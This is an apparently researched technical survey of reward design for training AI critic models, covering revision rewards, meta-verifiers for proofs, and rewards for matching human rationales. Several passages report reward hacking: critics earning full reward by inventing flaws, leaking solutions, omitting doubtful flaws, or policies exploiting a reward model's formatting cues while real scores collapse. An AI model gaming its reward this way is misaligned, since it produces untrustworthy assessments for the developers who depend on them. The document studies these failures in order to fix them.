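A strong reviser may fix an answer even when the critique is vague or false, because it gets a second attempt. In the experiments by Yu, Xiang and colleagues, revisions written without any critique had an average utility of 73%. Revisions written with the trained critic's feedback averaged 84%, about 11 points higher.

Xi and colleagues got an even clearer result when a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 revised the answers. On TheoremQA, a set of mathematics, science and finance problems, a fine-tuned critic gave the right verdict 24% of the time, but the reviser's accuracy still rose from 21.6% to 29.8%. With the Critique-RL critic, which was right 51% of the time, the reviser's accuracy rose to 30.4%. Doubling the accuracy of the verdicts added only 0.6 points, so most of the improvement probably came from having a second attempt.

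GRPO offers some protection, since the critic learns nothing from a group in which every critique leads to a correct revision. A strong reviser therefore doesn't consistently favour bad critiques, but it does make the reward weak and noisy. The following table compares an accurate critique with a vague one, using made-up success rates:

| Reviser | Success after accurate critique | Success after vague critique | Accurate one earns more | Vague one earns more | Tie |
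|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 50% | 10% | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| Strong | 95% | 90% | 9.5% | 4.5% | 86% |
| Strong, five revisions per critique | 95% | 90% | 33% | 14% | 53% |

The accurate critique is nine times as likely to receive the higher reward as the lower one with the weaker reviser, but only about twice as likely with the strong reviser, where most comparisons are ties. Averaging the reward over five revisions breaks many of these ties but takes five times as much computation.

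Tang and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Adding the revision reward raised success rates by 2.7 to 4.3 points when Qwen2.5-14B was the reviser. With a much stronger reviser of the same size, the effect ranged from −0.7 to +1.2 points. Each critic started from the same model as its reviser, so the critics also differed, and the reviser's strength may not be the only cause of the gap.

The most direct control for measuring a critic's contribution is to let the reviser try again without a critique. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) did this for models that carry out tasks such as online shopping. Late in training on the shopping task, a second attempt improved the score by 7.5 points with a critique and by 0.2 without one. Subtracting the 0.2 from every reward wouldn't improve GRPO training, though, because GRPO ignores the overall level of the rewards.

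### Checking the critique along with the revision

Developers can also check whether a critique helped improve the answer. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had small models criticise the answers of larger ones. They kept a critique only if the revised answer was correct and the critique met a rubric for relevance and usefulness as guidance. They added the rubric because correctness alone could admit critiques that were vague, irrelevant or "not actually responsible for the improvement."

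This filter was used to train the answering model, not the critic. The larger model learned to give, without a critique, the answer it would have given with one. Its average accuracy on a set of science questions rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the end of training. On an instruction-following test, it rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. These gains suggest that the filtered critiques were useful, but they don't show how much the rubric contributed. The filter also accepts critiques of answers that were already correct, if the revision is still correct.

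An earlier experiment in the same work shows that the quality of a critique matters more for some tasks than for others. The researchers took one critique of an answer to each question and reused it for all the model's answers to that question. They chose either a critique that had led to a repair or one that had turned a correct answer into a wrong one, where such critiques existed. The table gives the share of questions on which at least one of 16 attempts succeeded:

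| Critique | Science questions | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None, no revision | 83.8% | 77.8% |
| One that had broken a correct answer | 83.3% | 88.0% |
| One that had fixed a wrong answer | 92.4% | 90.9% |

On science questions, only the good critiques helped. On instruction-following tasks, answers improved greatly even after critiques with a record of doing harm. A reward based on revisions would therefore be much better at separating good critiques from bad ones on science questions.

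Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, built a similar check into the critic's reward. Their judge receives the instruction, the original answer, the critique and the revision. It assesses whether the critique identifies a real weakness, whether the reviser followed it, whether that aspect of the answer improved, and whether the revision still fits the instruction. The judge's score, from 1 to 10, is the reward.

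On writing and research tasks, an 8-billion-parameter critic trained this way outperformed critics rewarded only for the quality of the revision or only for that of the critique. It also outperformed an untrained critic with 120 billion parameters. This is good evidence for judging the critique and the revision together, though the reward still depends on a model's judgment, which is less certain than a test or a known answer.

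### When the reviser cannot act on a true critique

A correct critique can still earn no reward if the reviser doesn't understand it or can't make the change. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues examined this by varying the critic and the reviser one at a time. A judge rated larger critics' critiques more highly, but with the same reviser, they improved answers only slightly more on average than smaller critics' critiques did. Larger revisers followed the same critiques more closely than smaller ones and improved the answers more.

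Xie and colleagues saw a similar pattern before they trained their critic. With critiques from a 32-billion-parameter model that could see the test results, a reviser of the same size solved 50% more problems, but a 7-billion-parameter reviser solved 11% fewer. Neither model could solve many of the problems, so these percentages probably represent only a handful of problems.

One remedy is to improve the reviser first, as Xi and colleagues did by fine-tuning theirs on 12,000 example revisions before training the critic. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues alternate between training the critic and training the reviser, so that the critic adapts as the reviser improves. They deliberately favour critiques that their reviser can use. That makes sense if the critic's job is to help that model, but a human reviewer might learn more from a critique that the model couldn't act on.

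A developer who has tests can also reward the critic without using a reviser. In *ExecuCritic*, Cao and He (2026) train a critic to predict whether a program will pass and, if not, how it will fail, for example by timing out or raising an error. A correct diagnosis can earn credit even if no model could fix the program. The critic's scores then help train the model that writes the code. On six benchmarks, this model solved an average of 48.3% of problems, compared with 44.9% for one trained on test results alone. But a label such as "timeout" doesn't identify the faulty line, so this method teaches the critic less about explaining errors.

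### Giving away the solution

A critic can also solve the problem and put the solution in its critique. The reviser then only has to copy it, and the critic earns the full reward without explaining what was wrong.

*DeepCritic* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used revisions to test critics, not to train them. The researchers told one critic, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, to stop at the first wrong step, but it often continued to the end and produced the correct answer. Its critiques raised the reviser's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 74.0% to 80.0%, while those from the paper's own critic raised it to 77.2%. The researchers reported the DeepSeek-R1 result separately because it partly measured the critic's skill at solving problems.

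Tang and colleagues used rules to remove from their fine-tuning data any critiques that might reveal the solution. But the reward they used later doesn't penalise revealing it, so reinforcement learning could bring such critiques back. Using a weak critic probably reduces this risk, since it has fewer correct solutions to reveal. In one experiment by Jin, Li and colleagues, the critic solved only 40% of the competition problems on its own, while the model it criticised solved 72%.

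It isn't always clear what counts as giving away the solution. CriticGPT's recommendation to use `os.path.commonpath` was a useful part of its critique, but it was also most of the fix.

### Correct answers and false alarms

If the critic gets a reward of 1 whenever the revised answer is correct, then on an answer that is already correct, it gets the same reward for approving the answer as for raising a false alarm that the reviser ignores. It loses the reward only when a false alarm misleads the reviser into making the answer wrong. A stronger reviser is harder to mislead, so training with one does less to discourage false alarms.

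Tang and colleagues avoid this by giving the revision reward only when the answer was wrong and the critic correctly rejected it. For correct answers, the reward depends only on the verdict. *ProCrit* (2026), which trains a critic for sarcasm detection, rewards feedback only if it leads to a verifiable correction and treats other feedback as neutral. This removes the incentive to comment on everything, but that part of the reward still doesn't penalize harmless false alarms.

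*ReCrit* (2026) distinguishes all four outcomes. Fixing a wrong answer gets the largest reward, and breaking a correct one gets the largest penalty. Keeping a correct answer gets a smaller reward, and failing to fix a wrong one gets a small penalty. These weights may have less effect than they appear to. If every critique in a GRPO group concerns the same answer, only two of the four outcomes are possible, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap between their rewards. The weights matter if a group mixes correct and wrong answers, or if the algorithm doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

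Even with these corrections, the whole critique earns a single reward. Suppose a critic reports three flaws in a program, and only one is real. If the reviser fixes that one and ignores the others, the critic earns full reward, and training makes all three reports more likely, including the two false ones. Tests can also miss flaws. If no test requests a file from `/safedir_old`, a critic that explains the security hole earns no more than one that overlooks it. A developer has to check each reported flaw separately to reward the correct annotations and penalise the false ones.

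## Checking whether each reported flaw is real

If the reward depends only on the score a critic gives, the critic can earn full reward while reporting flaws that don't exist. Suppose a proof omits a special case but is otherwise sound, and experts give it half marks. A critic misses the omission, reports a gap in a valid step, and also gives half marks. It earns the full reward, and training makes the false report more likely.

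Shao and colleagues ran into this problem at DeepSeek while building DeepSeekMath-V2, a model that writes and checks mathematical proofs. They addressed it by having a meta-verifier check whether the reported flaws were real, which requires neither marked spans nor a reviser.

### The loophole

The critic summarises the flaws it finds in a proof and then gives one of three scores:

- **1:** the proof is complete and justifies every step.
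- **0.5:** the overall logic is sound, but the proof has minor errors or leaves out details.
- **0:** the proof has a fatal error or a critical gap.

For training data, the researchers collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked experts to score a sample of them. The critic's first reward was

R = R_format · R_score, with R_score = 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|

where *s*′ is the critic's score and *s* is the experts'. R_format is 1 if the critique has the required form and 0 otherwise. Nothing in the formula depends on which flaws the critic lists.

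Such a reward can still teach a critic to give better verdicts. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ProofVerifier*, trained critics to accept or reject whole proofs, and the largest critic's accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.4%. But the critiques sometimes degenerated into repeated phrases and loops. A random guess earns the reward half the time, so these critiques sometimes earned it by luck, and training made them more common. In the failed runs the researchers inspected, severe degradation often followed within 5 to 10 updates of the first signs. They added a second model that withholds the reward from garbled critiques, but it doesn't check the mathematics, so a fluent critique with an invented flaw can still earn the full reward.

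### How the meta-verifier closes it

Shao and colleagues asked experts to grade the critic's analyses as well as the proofs. They then used these grades to train the meta-verifier, which reads the problem, the proof and the analysis, and earns more the closer its grade is to the expert's. The grading rules are:

- **0** if every reported flaw is unfounded.
- **0.5** if some reported flaws are real and others are not.
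- **0.5** if no reported flaw is unfounded, but the wording is inaccurate or the score doesn't match the flaws.
- **1** otherwise.

A reported flaw passes only if it exists and the critic explains it accurately.

The meta-verifier's grade becomes a third factor in the critic's reward:

R = R_format · R_score · R_meta

These are the rewards for different critiques of the proof with the missing special case, assuming that the meta-verifier applies its rules correctly:

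| Critique | Score given | Reward before | Reward after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the missing case | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Reports the missing case and an invented gap | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Reports only an invented gap | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Reports nothing | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reports the missing case but calls it fatal | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Before the repair, a model received a higher reward for inventing a flaw than for reporting none, but now it receives a lower one. The formula multiplies the terms, so a correct score can't make up for reasons that are entirely false.

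The meta-verifier examines each reported flaw but gives the whole critique one grade. A critique that reports one real flaw and ten invented ones therefore gets the same 0.5 as a critique that reports one real flaw and one invented one. As with the revision reward, training still can't separate the good annotation from the bad ones.

### Did the analyses improve?

On held-out proofs, the average grade of the critic's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but the accuracy of its scores didn't change, so checking only the scores would not have revealed the improvement.

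However, the meta-verifier that assigned those grades had also supplied the reward, so the critic may have learned to make complaints that the meta-verifier accepts but an expert would reject. The critic could also have raised its grade by leaving out doubtful complaints, which makes a critique more precise but possibly less complete. Expert grades of the analyses before and after the change would be much stronger evidence.

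Other work uses more independent tests. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), GPT-5.5 compares each reported error with errors that expert referees found, and accepts a match only if both refer to the same specific defect. *FaithSieve* (2026) separates binary accuracy, which requires only the right verdict, from exact accuracy, which also requires the critic to name the first wrong step if the proof is flawed.

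### Why checking a flaw is easier than finding one

A meta-verifier is useful only if it makes fewer mistakes than the critic. Shao and colleagues argue that it can, because checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one. The meta-verifier only has to examine a particular claim about a particular step, while the critic has to search the whole proof without knowing what to look for.

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested how well gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, judged whole research-level proofs and single proposed errors in them. The chance that the model ranked a randomly chosen bad case as worse than a good one was 0.68 for whole proofs and 0.90 for proposed errors. These results support the argument that a proposed error is easier to judge than a whole proof, but the comparison isn't exact because the two tasks use different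 sets of cases and some proposed errors may be easy to dismiss.

OSVerify checks a proof using a proposer and a validator. The proposer splits the proof in two and then splits each half again, which gives up to seven overlapping pieces, including the whole proof. It looks for errors in each piece with access to the full proof. The validator then judges each proposed error 16 times, labeling it unreal, minor or serious each time. The proof's rejection score is the highest share of "serious" votes that any one error receives, since a single serious error is enough to invalidate a proof.

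Nie and colleagues also trained the validator with GRPO. In a valid proof, they labelled every proposed error as not serious. For invalid proofs, they gave the untrained validator the reference answer and had it judge each proposed error five times. They kept an error as a serious one if at least three judgments agreed, and discarded the rest. The table shows the share of invalid proofs that each method rejected while rejecting no more than 5% of valid ones:

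| Method | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 votes on the whole proof | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| Propose errors, then check each | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| The same with a trained validator | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

The researchers chose the rejection thresholds using the test proofs, so all these figures are somewhat optimistic. On FirstProof-Eval, the divided method did better at every computing budget they tried, so its advantage doesn't come only from extra computation.

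Using stronger models, OSVerify also found naturally occurring mistakes in all 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints it reviewed, and experts confirmed them. The preprints' main conclusions still held after the corrections. This result doesn't show how many false alarms OSVerify raised.

### Labelling new proofs automatically

As a proof-writing model improves, its errors become subtler and experts need longer to find them. Shao and colleagues therefore used the critic and the meta-verifier to label new proofs:

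1. The critic writes *n* independent analyses of a proof.
2. The meta-verifier checks each analysis that reports flaws *m* times. The analysis passes if most of the checks support it.
3. A program looks at the analyses that gave the lowest score. If at least *k* of them pass, the proof receives that score as its label.
4. If no analysis contains a flaw that survives checking, the label is 1.
5. In all other cases, the researchers discard the proof or send it to experts.

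For example, suppose *n* is 8 and *k* is 2. Five analyses give the proof a score of 1, two give it 0.5 and one gives it 0. Even if the analysis that gave 0 passes, one is fewer than *k*, so the proof gets no automatic label. If two analyses had given 0 and both had passed, the label would be 0.

Repeated checks are good at removing occasional mistakes. If the meta-verifier wrongly accepts an invented flaw 20% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, a majority of five checks will accept it only about 6% of the time. But the checks come from the same model, so if it consistently misapplies a theorem, all five may be wrong.

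The label of 1 is riskier because it depends on the critic finding nothing. If each analysis has only a 5% chance of finding a subtle flaw, all eight will usually miss it, but at least one of 64 will usually find it. If the critic can never find the flaw, the proof will always get a label of 1, no matter how many analyses the critic writes. Training then penalises any later critique that finds the flaw, just as it does when human annotators overlook one.

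This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgments but give no figure. Some indirect evidence also supports the label of 1. Experts who marked DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs judged that it had fully solved 20 problems from three recent competitions, and its proofs for those problems had passed all 64 of the model's own checks. These were the best proofs from an extensive search, though, so they are not typical of the proofs that need labels.

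### Flaws that go unreported

The meta-verifier does almost nothing about flaws the critic misses. Its instructions are to accept an analysis that reports no defects "even if there are obvious errors" in the proof. Only the score term penalises the omission, and only if the missed flaw would have changed the score.

Suppose a proof has three fatal errors. A critic that reports one of them and gives a score of 0 earns the full reward. Reporting a second error can't raise the reward, but it lowers it to 0.5 if the meta-verifier rejects that report. Over many such proofs, the critic learns to report only the error it is most confident in. Reporting one error may be enough to grade a proof, but an annotator should report all three.

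Checking reported flaws more accurately can't recover a flaw that the model didn't report. On Hard2Verify, Nie and colleagues' untrained validator already rejected nearly every invalid proof in which the proposer had found a serious error, so training the validator brought no further gain.

A meta-verifier can also look for omissions. In *ScalePRM* (2025), the meta-verifier reviews another model's step-by-step check of a mathematical solution. It is instructed to consider how it would check each step itself and whether the other model missed any errors. But looking for missed errors means searching the solution again, so the meta-verifier loses much of the advantage of having a specific claim to check.

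Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, instead gave the meta-verifier a list of the errors that experts had marked in each proof: the first fatal error and any minor errors before it. A critique scores 1 if it reports all of these and adds no important false alarm. It scores 0.75 if it finds the fatal error but misses some minor ones, 0.5 if it rejects the proof for mostly wrong or incomplete reasons, and 0 if its verdict is wrong. Missing flaws therefore lowers the reward, but a critic that reaches the right verdict with invented reasons still gets half of it.

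Kong and colleagues tested this reward on 94 held-out proofs against a reward for verdicts alone. The critic trained with this reward rejected 72.1% of invalid proofs, compared with 67.3% for the verdict-only critic, and accepted 66.1% of valid proofs, compared with 65.5%. Rewarding better reasons seems to have improved the verdicts too, though the gain on invalid proofs amounts to fewer than five proofs. Unlike DeepSeekMath-V2, the approach requires experts to write out the errors.

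### Labels from a proof assistant

*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) takes its step labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. A Claude model writes each step of a proof in both ordinary language and Lean, without seeing the results of the check. Steps before the first failure are labelled correct, and the failed step and all later ones are labelled wrong. A second model discards cases in which the mathematics was sound and only the formal version failed. The resulting dataset has 10,634 proofs, 4,264 of them labelled as flawed, and about 152,000 labelled steps. The errors are natural because Claude was always trying to write a correct proof.

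The researchers then trained critics that read only the ordinary-language version. For a flawed proof, the reward is

R = 0.7 · *R*_c · *R*_i + 0.3 · *V*

where *R*_c is the share of correct steps that the critic labels correct, *R*_i is the share of wrong steps that it labels wrong, and *V* is 1 if the overall verdict is right and 0 otherwise. Suppose the last two steps of a six-step proof are wrong. A critic that flags only the last step earns 0.7 · 1 · 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.65. One that flags every step gets the verdict right but earns only 0.3, because it labels no correct step as correct. The formula therefore penalises both omissions and false alarms.

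On 200 held-out proofs, a 4-billion-parameter critic labelled every step correctly 74.7% of the time, up from 48.2% before training. The same model trained on PRM800K, a large set of human step labels, reached 60.3%. The PRM800K version also scored lower on three of four outside benchmarks, but higher on the fourth, which consists of short solutions similar to its training data. No experiment separates the effect of the label source from the effect of the proof type.

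The Lean labels also contain many false flaws. Claude Opus 5 reviewed 30 flagged steps from each of the two most common types of mathematical error and judged 13 of each 30 sound. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues explain that most of these were correct steps whose formal versions had failed and that the second model had misclassified. Formal checking is exact, but it applies only to the formal version of a step. The reward also does not depend on the critic's explanation, so a critic can be rewarded for flagging the right step for the wrong reason.

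### Checking reasons without a reference

Proof assistants are rarely available outside mathematics, and expert explanations are expensive. *Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduces DeCert, which grades a critic's reasons without reference explanations. Its critics choose the better of two answers and explain the choice. The training data includes the preferred answer for each pair but no reasons.

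DeCert breaks an explanation into individual claims and gives it three scores between 0 and 1:

- **Soundness:** a model checks whether each claim is true of the answers and follows from the claims it relies on. If a claim is false, every conclusion drawn from it loses credit too.
- **Coverage:** another model, which doesn't see the explanation, lists up to six important issues in the two answers. The score is the weighted share of these that the explanation addresses with valid claims.
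- **Decision support:** this measures whether the established points would justify the verdict even if everything left open favoured the other answer.

For science questions, correctness counts for 0.40 of the decision, following instructions for 0.25, completeness for 0.20 and clarity for 0.15. If an explanation establishes only that answer A is more correct, the other three criteria, which total 0.60, could all favour B. The margin is 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20, which DeCert converts to a score of (1 − 0.20)/2 = 0.40. If the explanation also establishes that A follows the instructions better, the score rises to 0.65.

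The overall quality is the cube root of the product of the three scores, so high scores on two can't offset a very low score on the third. In one example, the question is how many hours light takes to travel 7.15 × 10¹² metres. Answer A correctly gives about 6.62 hours. Answer B divides by 3,600 where it should multiply, and gives about five minutes. Two critiques prefer A. The first identifies the conversion error, while the second calls B's five minutes "factually correct" and prefers A mainly for its presentation. Both score 1 for decision support, but the second scores only 0.23 for soundness and 0.5 for coverage, which brings its overall score to 0.49, compared with 0.98 for the first.

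To train a critic, Sun and colleagues sample eight critiques of each pair of answers. If some verdicts are right and others wrong, they pair the best critique with the worst, always ranking critiques with correct verdicts above those with wrong ones. If all the verdicts are right, they pair the critiques with the best and worst reasons, as long as the quality scores differ by more than 0.25. The critic then learns to prefer the better critique in each pair. About 3,000 of the 8,000 pairs came from groups in which every verdict was right, so a reward based only on the verdict would have scored both critiques the same.

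| Model | Training | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Verdicts only | 63.3% | 39.1% |
| | DeCert | 67.0% | 42.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Verdicts only | 73.5% | 48.3% |
| | DeCert | 76.2% | 52.0% |

RM-Bench and JudgeBench test verdicts on new material, and JudgeBench counts a verdict only if it stays correct when the answers swap places. The explanations also improved, as the rate of conclusions that didn't follow from the stated reasons fell from 21.5% to 3.3%. When the researchers edited an answer so that an important issue changed, the Llama critic updated its assessment in 88.9% of cases, up from 64.5%.

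Some of this evidence comes from outside the method's own scoring, unlike the evidence for DeepSeekMath-V2. On a separate test that compares a critic's reasons with human checklists, the average score was 0.206 before training, 0.221 after training without the pairs that differed only in their reasons, and 0.262 after training with them. Most of the gain came from those pairs, though the agreement is still low.

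The scoring is again weakest at detecting omissions. Sun and colleagues tested it by planting faults in 2,000 critiques. The combined score fell noticeably for 92.0% of critiques with a reversed verdict and 89.5% of those with fabricated evidence, but for only 67.4% of those with key issues removed. On 500 examples, the model that lists the important issues found only 29% of the issues that people had listed, and only 32% of the issues it named matched theirs. If a real problem is missing from the model's list, a critic's coverage score is the same whether or not it points that problem out.

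## Comparing the critic's reasons with human reasons

People who choose between two answers often write down their reasons. These reasons show what a good critique should mention, so a developer can use them to penalise a critic for omitting an important flaw as well as for inventing one. Methods that check only the flaws a critic reports, such as the one used for DeepSeekMath-V2, do little to discourage omissions.

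Most of this research is on generative reward models that criticise two answers and then choose the better one. Much of it should also apply to annotating a single answer, because many human reasons describe a specific fault in one answer and would make good annotations if someone marked the text containing the fault. But people may leave out a flaw that both answers share, since it doesn't explain their preference. And because the model must always choose one answer, this training never teaches it to report no flaws.

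### Why a right verdict can have wrong reasons

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user says they froze during a presentation. One answer is sympathetic and offers advice in a bulleted list, while the other lectures the user about the amygdala. The critic prefers the sympathetic answer, as people would, but only because the list is easy to scan.

Two-way choices make this kind of luck common. Suppose a critic understands 60% of the comparisons and guesses on the rest. It is right about 80% of the time, and a quarter of its correct verdicts are lucky guesses. If it instead understood 60% of a set of mathematics problems, and its guesses on the rest succeeded 1% of the time, fewer than 1% of its correct answers would be lucky.

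*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models reach right verdicts for flawed reasons. On mathematics problems, models very rarely reached the right answer through invalid reasoning. On HelpSteer3, a collection of comparisons that people explained in writing, the paper counted a model's reasons as flawed if they had too little in common with people's main arguments. By this measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave flawed reasons for 26% of its right verdicts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet for 34%, and RM-R1, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, for 44%. When a verdict was wrong, the reasons were almost always flawed too.

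Lai and colleagues call the same problem spurious correctness. They had Gemini 3 Pro compare each critique with a reference explanation, and found these shares of right verdicts with flawed reasons on three sets of comparisons:

| Model | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5.6% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5, thinking | 11.7% | 3.4% | 6.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.4% | 4.8% | 8.3% |
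| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 12.5% | 5.1% | 8.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 29.5% | 18.9% | 26.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 37.9% | 16.2% | 40.7% |
| RRM-32B | 59.0% | 36.7% | 62.4% |

Stronger models generally had lower rates. The results for Gemini 3 Pro are probably too favourable, because it also wrote the reference explanations and judged the matches.

Guessing alone can't explain the highest rates of lucky verdicts. RRM-32B, a reward model trained on verdicts, was right in 74.7% of the HelpSteer3 comparisons. If it had understood some comparisons and guessed on the rest, about 34% of its right verdicts would have been lucky, but the actual rate was 59%. It may rely on cues such as length or formatting, which often point to the better answer. Some of its reasons may also be valid but different from the reference.

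The rate also depends on how researchers measure it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate on HelpSteer3 was 26% in one study and 12% in the other, so the figures are more useful for comparing models within a study than across studies.

### Three ways to score agreement

An example from Wang, Liu and colleagues shows what a reward for reasons has to measure. A user asks for "powerful ads for Tips, play your game in advance to relieve stress", with a "count limit 100". People preferred answer B and gave four reasons:

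- Answer A leaves out the product name, "Tips".
- Answer A uses hashtags, which don't suit an advertisement.
- Answer A exceeds 100 characters.
- Answer B leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, also preferred B. o3 mentioned three of the four points, missing only the hashtags. o3-mini mentioned none of them and praised B's emojis and clear labels instead.

Wang, Liu and colleagues measure how well a critic's reasons match people's reasons, which they call rationale consistency. A language model splits people's explanations into separate points and keeps only those that describe specific problems. A second model then matches each human point with at most one of the critic's, giving partial credit for partial matches. The score is the total credit divided by the number of human points. In one example, o3 scores 0.75 and o3-mini scores 0. Across 19 models,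 the best scored only about 0.4.

For training, the researchers use a version that depends on the order of the reasons, called average precision. The critic lists its reasons from most to least important. At each reason that matches a human one, a program calculates the share of reasons so far that match. It then adds up these shares and divides by the number of human reasons. If the critic lists four reasons and all but the third match, the score is

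(1/1 + 2/2 + 3/4) / 4 ≈ 0.69

If the unmatched reason comes first, the score is only (1/2 + 2/3 + 3/4) / 4 ≈ 0.48. The reward is this score if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. When the reward depended only on the reasons, the critic gave verdicts that contradicted them.

Lai and colleagues use an all-or-nothing reward. A matching model picks out the decisive points in a reference explanation and checks whether the critic identifies them. The reward is 1 if the critic identifies them and gives the right verdict, and 0 otherwise. In the example, a critic would probably have to identify the missing name and the length limit, but could leave out the hashtags.

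The reference explanations in R-Align come only partly from people. For HelpSteer3, Gemini 3 Pro combined several people's explanations into one. The other training data had no explanations, so Gemini was told which answer was better and wrote a justification. R-Align therefore also teaches the critic to imitate a stronger model, and its results don't isolate the value of human reasons.

Wang, Wang and colleagues take a middle course with a method called RM-NLHF. A language model extracts the core arguments from the human explanation and from the critique, and calculates the F1 between the two lists. The reward is

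- −1 if the output has the wrong format,
- 0 if the verdict is wrong,
- 1 if the verdict is right but the F1 is 0.5 or less,
- 1 + λ if the verdict is right and the F1 is above 0.5,

where λ sets the value of good reasons.

The F1 of core arguments was chosen as the measure after 49 critiques were labelled by hand as correct or flawed. With GPT-5 mini as the matching model, it predicted 42 of the 49 labels (85.71%). This is the accuracy of the reward signal, not the trained critic, and with so few cases its 95% interval runs from roughly 73% to 93%. Without the human explanations, GPT-5 mini judged the critiques with only 49% accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy was 92% with the explanations and 73% without them. Human reasons therefore seem to make checking much easier, especially for a weaker model.

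### Training on verdicts alone and on reasons too

Training on verdicts alone often made critics' reasons worse. The first two rows of this table give rationale consistency as a percentage, where higher is better. The other rows give the share of correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 that had flawed reasons, where lower is better.

| Measure | Before training | Verdicts only | Verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
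| Consistency, HelpSteer3 | 25.1% | 21.1% | 37.2% |
| Consistency, creative writing | 23.9% | 16.8% | 25.3% |
| Flawed reasons, Qwen3-8B | 45.8% | 44.6% | 34.6% |
| Flawed reasons, Qwen3-14B | 40.0% | 46.9% | 29.2% |

Lai and colleagues found that verdict-only training raised the rate of flawed reasons in five of six comparisons across their three benchmarks, even though it usually made the verdicts more accurate. Consistency improved only slightly on the creative writing collection, probably because none of the human reasons used in training came from it.

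Wang, Liu and colleagues also found that training on verdicts alone raised the share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other from 18% to 62%. When training also rewarded reasons, the share fell to almost zero. Some of this drop may reflect a change of format, because the human lists contained only problems, so praise could never match them. However, a list of specific problems is the right format for training a flaw annotator.

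Rewarding reasons also improved verdicts. Qwen3-14B reached 79.1% accuracy on JudgeBench, compared with 70.0% when trained on verdicts alone. On RM-Bench, it reached 86.7%, compared with 83.6%.

Reasons can matter even to a developer who uses only the verdicts. Lai and colleagues trained a policy (the model that writes the answers) with each of two reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. The reward models were nearly equally accurate, but RRM-32B gave flawed reasons more often. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B received steadily higher rewards as its test scores collapsed. If a reward model gives higher scores to answers because they have bulleted lists, the policy can learn to write more lists instead of better answers.

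In one study, the average score of a policy trained with a reward model correlated at 0.92 to 0.96 with how often that reward model gave the right verdict for the right reasons, but at 0.22 to 0.38 with its accuracy alone. The exact figures are uncertain because the researchers tested only a handful of reward models, several of which they had trained themselves, but the difference is large.

### Extending the reward to data without written reasons

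Most comparison data records only which answer people preferred. RM-NLHF extends its reward to such data with a reward model called MetaRM. MetaRM is trained on the examples with human reasons to predict a critique's reward from the question, both answers and the critique itself. In the main experiment, about 36,000 of the 164,000 comparisons had written reasons.

MetaRM has to keep learning because the critic's writing changes during training. When Wang, Wang and colleagues froze MetaRM, its accuracy gradually declined. They also found that rewarding reasons on half of the data and only verdicts on the other half worked worse than rewarding only verdicts on all of it, perhaps because the two halves gave conflicting training signals.

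The 7-billion-parameter critic averaged 63.4% accuracy over seven benchmarks with MetaRM and 61.6% without any reward for reasons. (The 63.4% is the mean of the seven scores listed in the paper, which reports an average of 64.8% for the full method.) Giving credit for good reasons even when the verdict was wrong lowered the average to 62.8%.

MetaRM's output is a single number, so the critic doesn't learn which point it missed. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, replace the number with a list of keypoints, specific claims that a good critique of the two answers should make. An example is that answer B gets a multiplication wrong. Training works as follows:

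1. The critic writes eight critiques of a pair of answers, each ending in a verdict.
2. A generator reads the question and the two answers, without seeing the critiques or the right verdict, and lists one to five keypoints.
3. A verifier labels each keypoint for each critique. The label is "matched" if the critique makes the point fully and correctly, "missing" if it omits the point or covers only part of it, and "incorrect" if it contradicts the point.
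4. A program converts the labels into a score called Keypoint-F1.

If *m* keypoints are matched, *u* are missing and *e* are incorrect, then

precision = *m* / (*m* + *e*)

recall = *m* / (*m* + *u* + *e*)

Keypoint-F1 = 2*m* / (2*m* + *u* + 2*e*)

With 3 matched, 1 missing and 1 incorrect, the score is 6 / (6 + 1 + 2) ≈ 0.67. An incorrect keypoint costs more than a missing one because it lowers both precision and recall:

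| Matched | Missing | Incorrect | Keypoint-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

This precision covers only the keypoints, so it doesn't measure what share of the reported flaws are real. A critique that matches all five keypoints and adds three invented flaws still scores 1. The formula is also undefined when there are no keypoints, which should be the case for a single answer with no flaws.

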